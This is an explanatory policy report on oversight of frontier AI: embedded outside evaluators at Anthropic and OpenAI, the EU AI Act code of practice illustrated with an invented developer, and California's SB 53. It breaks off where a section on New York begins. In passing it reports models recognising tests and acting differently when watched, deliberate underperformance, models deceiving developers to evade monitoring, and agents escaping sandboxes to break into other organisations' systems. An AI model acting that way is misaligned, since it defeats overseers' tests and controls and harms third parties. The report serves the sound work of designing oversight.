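Anthropic had worked with outside evaluators before. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) after seeing both redacted and unredacted drafts. For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). In October 2026, the evaluators stayed on for the first time.

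Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. When the need is great enough, Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture after internal approval.

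METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR is so far the only evaluator at this level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at the lowest of three levels, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

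OpenAI had run a small trial that summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, whose terms appear in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

| Team | Size and length | Access | Limits on publication |
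|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed questions, models and periods, and approved staff | Redactions of confidential evidence; restrictions on using what staff say |
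| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI's newer terms are better than those of its summer trial in one respect, because they let Apollo and Transluce explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. In the summer trial, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could not tell the public what OpenAI had removed from their summary.

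OpenAI's embedded assessment programme still falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the whole programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

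The restrictions on talking to staff matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An engineer who wanted to warn Apollo about a manager would have good reason to keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

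OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It is right about the lack of standards, which is a reason to write some, but that doesn't explain why its first attempt was so much narrower than Anthropic's a month earlier.

Even Anthropic's version has too few people for the job its chief executive described. He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established process, whereas six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell would still rather have the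 six researchers than none.

Confidentiality rules also limit how quickly embedded evaluators can warn anyone else. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Clubic reports that METR's embedded team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes a similar rule for unreleased models in general, which only the researchers directly involved may know about and which they discuss by code name. Companies would probably not let evaluators in without such rules, since they fear losing trade secrets to rivals. Under these rules, OpenAI would normally learn from METR about a dangerous property found at Anthropic only after METR had published it.

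### Models that recognise a test

All four arrangements depend on tests that show how a model would behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

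Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13 per cent of trials run by an automated system. In one clumsy test of its political views, the model told the testers it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest. Anthropic worried that earlier models might have recognised that a scenario was fictional and just played along.

How much this distorts the results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13 per cent of tests, testers will measure misbehaviour in 8.7 per cent of cases, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure 1 per cent and may conclude that the model is safe. The 13 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 could also be an underestimate, since a model may notice a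 test without mentioning it.

Anthropic responded by making its scenarios more realistic. That should help, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting an artificial scenario. Another approach is to rely less on staged tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for attempts by models to subvert their controls during OpenAI's ordinary internal work, and to check whether training rewarded such behaviour. A model at work has less reason to suspect a test. But records of ordinary work only cover situations that have already come up, so they provide little evidence about rare emergencies. Apollo will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable, because monitoring a model's reasoning only helps if the warning signs appear in it.

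### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

A developer might not invite back an evaluator that criticises it. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. It also reported that experts were concerned because the companies choose their own reviewers.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part of that standard. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts model access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computation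 and must approve the staff that Transluce sends.

Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic pays the consultancy directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Accenture would therefore fail the test a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire is a doubtful case too. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

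The developers' best reply is that METR challenged Anthropic over the automated research threshold despite depending on developers. This is evidence of independence, but METR has the strongest reputation of any evaluator, and a newer organisation that needed its first contract might be more careful about what it said. Disclosure also helps, since readers can discount a report if they know what the evaluator could not see. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose limits on their access.

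None of this prevents a developer from ending the arrangement or choosing a more lenient evaluator next time, but a law could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of federal-style legislation on frontier AI, and some states are already moving towards compulsory audits. If someone other than the developer also chose and paid the evaluator, most of the conflict of interest would disappear.

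### What a common test protocol would have to fix

When developers each run their own tests in their own way, their scores can't be compared. Having one neutral body test every model, as CAISI did, would help, but that body can test only the models it can get, and a single public set of questions soon loses its value as developers train on similar material. The science is also changing quickly, and the Frontier Model Forum describes its technical report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practice. A protocol would therefore work better if it standardised the testing conditions rather than the questions.

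Of the test conditions, effort can change a score most. Suppose two companies have identical models that succeed at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts. The first allows one attempt and reports 20 per cent. The second allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. Since the chance of ten failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, it reports 89 per cent. A protocol would have to fix the number of attempts, the time and the computing budget, and say whether testers may fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow task). METR's predecessor, ARC, wanted to fine-tune GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's view that a reliable judgment would require ARC to do its own fine-tuning and to have the final version of the model.

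ARC needed the final version because a model can change between an early test and its release, while Apollo wants testing to begin earlier because a model can be dangerous before it is finished. Both reasons are sound, so a protocol would have to require tests at several points in training and a last one before release. It could set those points by the amount of computation used, so that developers couldn't pick a convenient moment.

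Internal deployment needs its own rule, because companies never release some models and use others internally for months before releasing them. Transluce will work with at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it may not publish any results about that model. A common protocol could treat the first substantial internal use as a kind of release, with its own tests and report, so that the public record doesn't omit the models whose risks are hardest for outsiders to observe.

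A common format for reports would let readers compare results without guessing how testers got them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Reports would also need to include failed attempts and margins of error. Even then, the *International AI Safety Report* cautions, performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

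A protocol would also have to specify who receives the results and how soon. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms list no other recipient for the unredacted version. Most of the gap in the pathogen example would close if serious findings also had to go to a government institute within a few days, and from there to other developers in a form that doesn't help attackers. Such a rule would also require the companies to give up some of the control over publication that they have been negotiating to keep.

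## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, already requires developers who sell their most capable models in the EU to show a public authority much of what they would prefer to keep private. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models and has been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a developer can comply.

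### How the code relates to the law

The Act has two layers of duties. Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by threatening public health or security.

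A model normally falls under Article 55 because of the total computation used to train it. ISMS.online, a compliance company, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the duties by stopping just short of the threshold. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert from the panel, which advises the AI Office, can lead to a designation.

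The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security covers Article 55 of the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the article into ten commitments. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory that follows it in breach of the Act.

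### Who signed, and what refusal changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the other two for "overreach", TechInformed reported. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures he thought went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

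Refusing to sign the code doesn't remove any of a developer's legal duties. Meta still has to show by some other route that it complies with Article 55, and xAI has to do the same for its transparency and copyright duties. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The code may also set the standard for developers that haven't signed. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

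This largely solves the problem of the developer who stays outside an agreement. Meta can't gain an advantage over OpenAI in Europe just by not signing. To avoid the rules, it would have to keep a model off the European market or bet that the AI Office won't catch it. Developers get more time for older models, and have until 2 August 2027 to bring anything released before 2 August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

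### One model's path through the code

Suppose an invented developer called Larkfield has signed the code and is training a model called Heron with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold.

Larkfield has to notify the Commission. It must approve a safety framework within four weeks of doing so and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework looks much like the ones companies wrote after the Seoul summit, but it must also include an estimate of when Larkfield will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and specify points during training at which Larkfield will run quick tests.

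The first task is to identify Heron's risks. Four are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Larkfield must also look for other risks, such as risks to democratic processes or from the concentration of power. It writes scenarios for each risk. In a cyberattack scenario, for example, a criminal gang might use Heron to break into hospital networks.

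Larkfield then analyses each risk. It gathers background evidence such as incident records, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The code sets stricter rules for the tests. Larkfield's testers must be at least as good at drawing out Heron's abilities as the gang would be, and they must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most of these evaluations.

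Larkfield then sets its acceptance criteria by defining measurable tiers of capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that Heron hasn't reached. Suppose the second cyber tier begins where a model completes half of a set of simulated break-ins, and Heron completes 42 per cent. The code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin, to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't specify a figure. If Larkfield sets the margin at 10 percentage points, it has to treat Heron as scoring 52 per cent, which puts it in the second tier, whereas a margin of 5 would leave Heron below that tier.

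Larkfield may continue to develop, sell or use Heron only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification and analysis. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, but it is still committed to this rule as a signatory of the code. But as with the old pledge, the company decides which risks are acceptable.

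If Larkfield chose the larger margin and needs more safeguards, it could filter Heron's answers or give only vetted users access to Heron's hacking abilities. These measures must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to train them away. Larkfield must also protect the weights from outsiders, which the code takes to mean roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must protect against insiders too, and the code counts AI models among them. The measures listed in the code include sandboxes, isolated environments that a model is not supposed to be able to leave, though OpenAI's agents got out of one before they attacked Hugging Face.

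### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Qualified outside evaluators must test Heron in addition to Larkfield's own testing, and they must not depend on Larkfield financially, operationally or through its management. There are two exceptions.

The first is for a model about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The earlier model must have been through the code's process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Larkfield also needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, so it couldn't normally use a rival's model. A new flagship will rarely qualify, because better scores are usually the reason for releasing it.

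The second exception applies if Larkfield looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse than the first, because there are few experienced evaluators and a company that offered them unattractive terms could end up without one. Larkfield would at least have to justify itself to the AI Office.

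After release, Larkfield must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow Larkfield's disclosure procedure, the company can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would itself increase the danger. METR has been asking developers for timely publication, and signatories to the code have already agreed to this deadline.

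### The model report and the incident deadlines

Larkfield must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day Heron goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report explains why Larkfield considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and Larkfield's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks Larkfield is acting in good faith, Larkfield can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter one first. Larkfield has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

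Larkfield then has to monitor how people use Heron and update the report if its reasoning no longer holds. Larkfield must normally send the AI Office an update every six months while Heron is among its most capable models on the market.

If something goes seriously wrong, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
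|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Larkfield must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for reporting a cyber breach is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death, presumably because a breach can spread before officials hear about it.

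The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If Heron breaks into a hospital on 1 March and Larkfield first suspects it on 1 May, the report is due on 6 May. Such a delay is realistic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The code requires developers to watch for incidents, including by checking media and police reports, but they may still miss some.

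### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's mildest power is to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Office can carry out this evaluation before the model is released.

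The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) considers this remark a new kind of public warning in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. That might still be less than a company expects to earn by releasing a model early. A ban on sales is harder to treat as a business expense. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more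 than a fine.

The AI Office has also opened a channel where people who work for developers can report breaches anonymously. An OpenAI engineer who is afraid to talk to Apollo's embedded team could write to the AI Office instead. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate complaints channel.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and that recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission enclosed guidance on conducting an outside evaluation. A second set of requests dealt with copyright and training data.

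No Chinese developer has signed the code, so the requests to Chinese developers show that the Commission is also applying the Act to non-signatories. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission records that on 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO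 reports that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point it had not fined anyone over the incidents.

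A case would depend partly on whether the Act applies to tests. The Act has an exemption for research, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think it puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources disagree and argue that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

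The code partly supports the Commission's position. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess risks throughout development, before and after release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it implements. The companies' position also looks weaker for models already on sale, because KultureGeek describes the exemption as covering research before a product reaches the market. If the exemption does protect pre-release tests, the Act has a serious gap, since the summer's incidents suggest that testing is one of the most dangerous stages of a model's lifecycle.

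### How far the code goes beyond existing practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or adopted voluntarily. The comparison doesn't necessarily hold for the final text.

METR's comparison of company frameworks gives another indication, although METR designed it for a different purpose. METR found that signatories' frameworks lacked several elements the code requires. For example, xAI's had no conditions for halting development. Cohere's had no capability thresholds, but the code would require them only if Cohere had a model with systemic risk.

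Even a developer whose framework had everything METR looked for may have to do more to comply with the code. For example, the code requires measurable tiers for hacking and manipulation, but Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no thresholds for either. A company can meet that requirement in a separate document for the AI Office, so its public policy may not show everything it has agreed to do.

### Objections

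The code leaves the most important choice to the company, which sets its own tiers and margin. It therefore keeps the main weakness of the companies' own frameworks. Larkfield chose a margin of 10 points, and a margin of 5 would have kept Heron out of the stricter tier.

Under the code, a developer now has to defend its choice of criteria to an authority that can test the model. Officials who read several companies' reports can ask why one of them allows half as much margin as its rivals, and over time their questions could bring the criteria closer together. This is an improvement on a framework that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. But officials may first see Larkfield's criteria only about a week before release, and the full results on the day itself. The code doesn't require their approval, so unless they step in early, a model can reach customers because of a bad decision before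 officials have read the reasoning behind it.

Meta's complaint about measures that go beyond the Act is partly about the cost of compliance. The Commission answers that signing makes compliance cheaper, but neither gives a figure. The code reduces some of the work, since developers needn't repeat assessments that are still valid and smaller companies can send less detailed reports. For the largest developers, time probably matters more than paperwork. Twenty business days of testing would use up about half of a two-month lead. But the delay shortens a developer's lead only if its rivals don't have to wait as well, and Article 55 applies to them all.

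The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about four people for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety requests, fewer than the six METR has inside Anthropic.

The Commission now has some help enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts in June. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had warned in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025)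 that national quotas would make it harder to recruit the best people for the panel, because every member state gets at least one seat and 80 per cent of the experts must come from the EU or four neighbouring countries. However good its members are, the panel can only advise, so the AI Office's own staff still have to read the reports, notice errors and be willing to challenge a company that knows far more about its model than they do.

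## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the binding rules for frontier developers in the United States come from the states. California's law came into force in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from then until January 2028. All three build on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing, and they differ most in how compliance with those frameworks is checked.

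### Whom California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Heron, the invented model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would be at half of California's threshold. But the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Heron would exceed the threshold if Larkfield used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve it.

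Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts training one that is meant to pass it, is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no product on sale could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without being subject to most of the law. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

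Suppose that Larkfield has $2 billion in revenue and has trained Heron past the threshold, so that the whole law applies.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

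- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gang directed Heron through each step of a break-in at a hospital network, California's condition about human oversight might exclude the attack, however much damage it did, because people were supervising the model. The European code would require Larkfield to plan for such an attack. Its list also includes large-scale manipulation, which California's omits.

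California's definition is stricter about information than some companies' own definitions. It excludes only answers that the public could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Larkfield therefore couldn't excuse Heron by showing that a rival's model gives the same instructions, though Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold seems to allow that excuse.

### What a developer has to publish and file

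Larkfield must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

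The Legislature required developers to describe how they approach the ten subjects, but it set no threshold or minimum safeguard, and none of the subjects is a condition for halting development or release. Larkfield can also lower a threshold at any time, provided it explains the change afterwards.

The law adds a penalty for breaking the promises that remain, which gives companies a reason to put their firmest promises in some other document. Nathan Calvin made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework."

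When Larkfield releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report by the day of release. Every frontier developer's report must include basic information such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Most large developers already publish a document called a system card with each new model, and this meets the requirement if it contains all the same information.

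Larkfield does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

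Larkfield may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, though this ban doesn't apply to a reasonable statement made in good faith that turns out to be wrong.

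### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An event qualifies in one of four ways:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
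- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The definition is narrow. If thieves copied Heron's weights but hurt nobody, Larkfield would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office and no clear duty to tell California. The same would be true if a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. One proposal was to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

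OpenAI had asked for something similar in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. OpenAI's own agents had just engaged in such conduct, and its request implied that the law did not cover it.

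### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or any violation of SB 53, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

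A developer can't punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

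Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update each person who uses it monthly on the investigation, and show the reports to the company's officers and directors every quarter, except for reports that accuse them.

These provisions protect only some employees. An engineer who works on product design, for example, has no protection under them for reporting a danger that breaks no law, although California's general whistleblower statute still covers reports of lawbreaking. The provisions also don't protect reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

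### Penalties

In California, a large developer can pay at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For Larkfield, that is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue. The maximum European fine would be 3 per cent, or $60 million. If skipping a promised test brought Heron to market two months early, and the head start was worth $20 million, the Californian fine wouldn't deter Larkfield even if detection were certain. Fines for several violations could add up, but probably not to $20 million.

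The section on penalties names only large developers, so it provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

SB 53 therefore works mainly through publicity. In a Stag Hunt, where each developer does best by cooperating if the others do, a public promise backed by even a small penalty could raise developers' confidence in each other. That confidence would rise much more if someone regularly checked whether companies kept their promises.

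### The first year of SB 53

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks. The law is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

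So far, California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, interview staff or demand the full assessment behind a summary. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the bill he had signed "does a little, not enough". Developers must keep unredacted documents for five years, which helps investigators who already suspect a problem but doesn't prompt an investigation.

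The public knows even less, because incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports are all exempt from records requests. The state's first anonymised accounts of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and system cards but can't tell how many incidents the companies reported or how many they should have reported.

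Singer and colleagues acknowledge that in the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Publishing frameworks didn't prevent that. Singer and colleagues still regard the law as a critical first step, and they want California to build up its supply of evaluators, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

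Several contributors know the system well but aren't detached from it, because they have since taken jobs close to the subject. One went to the Office of Emergency Services, another went to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI.

### What New York changes

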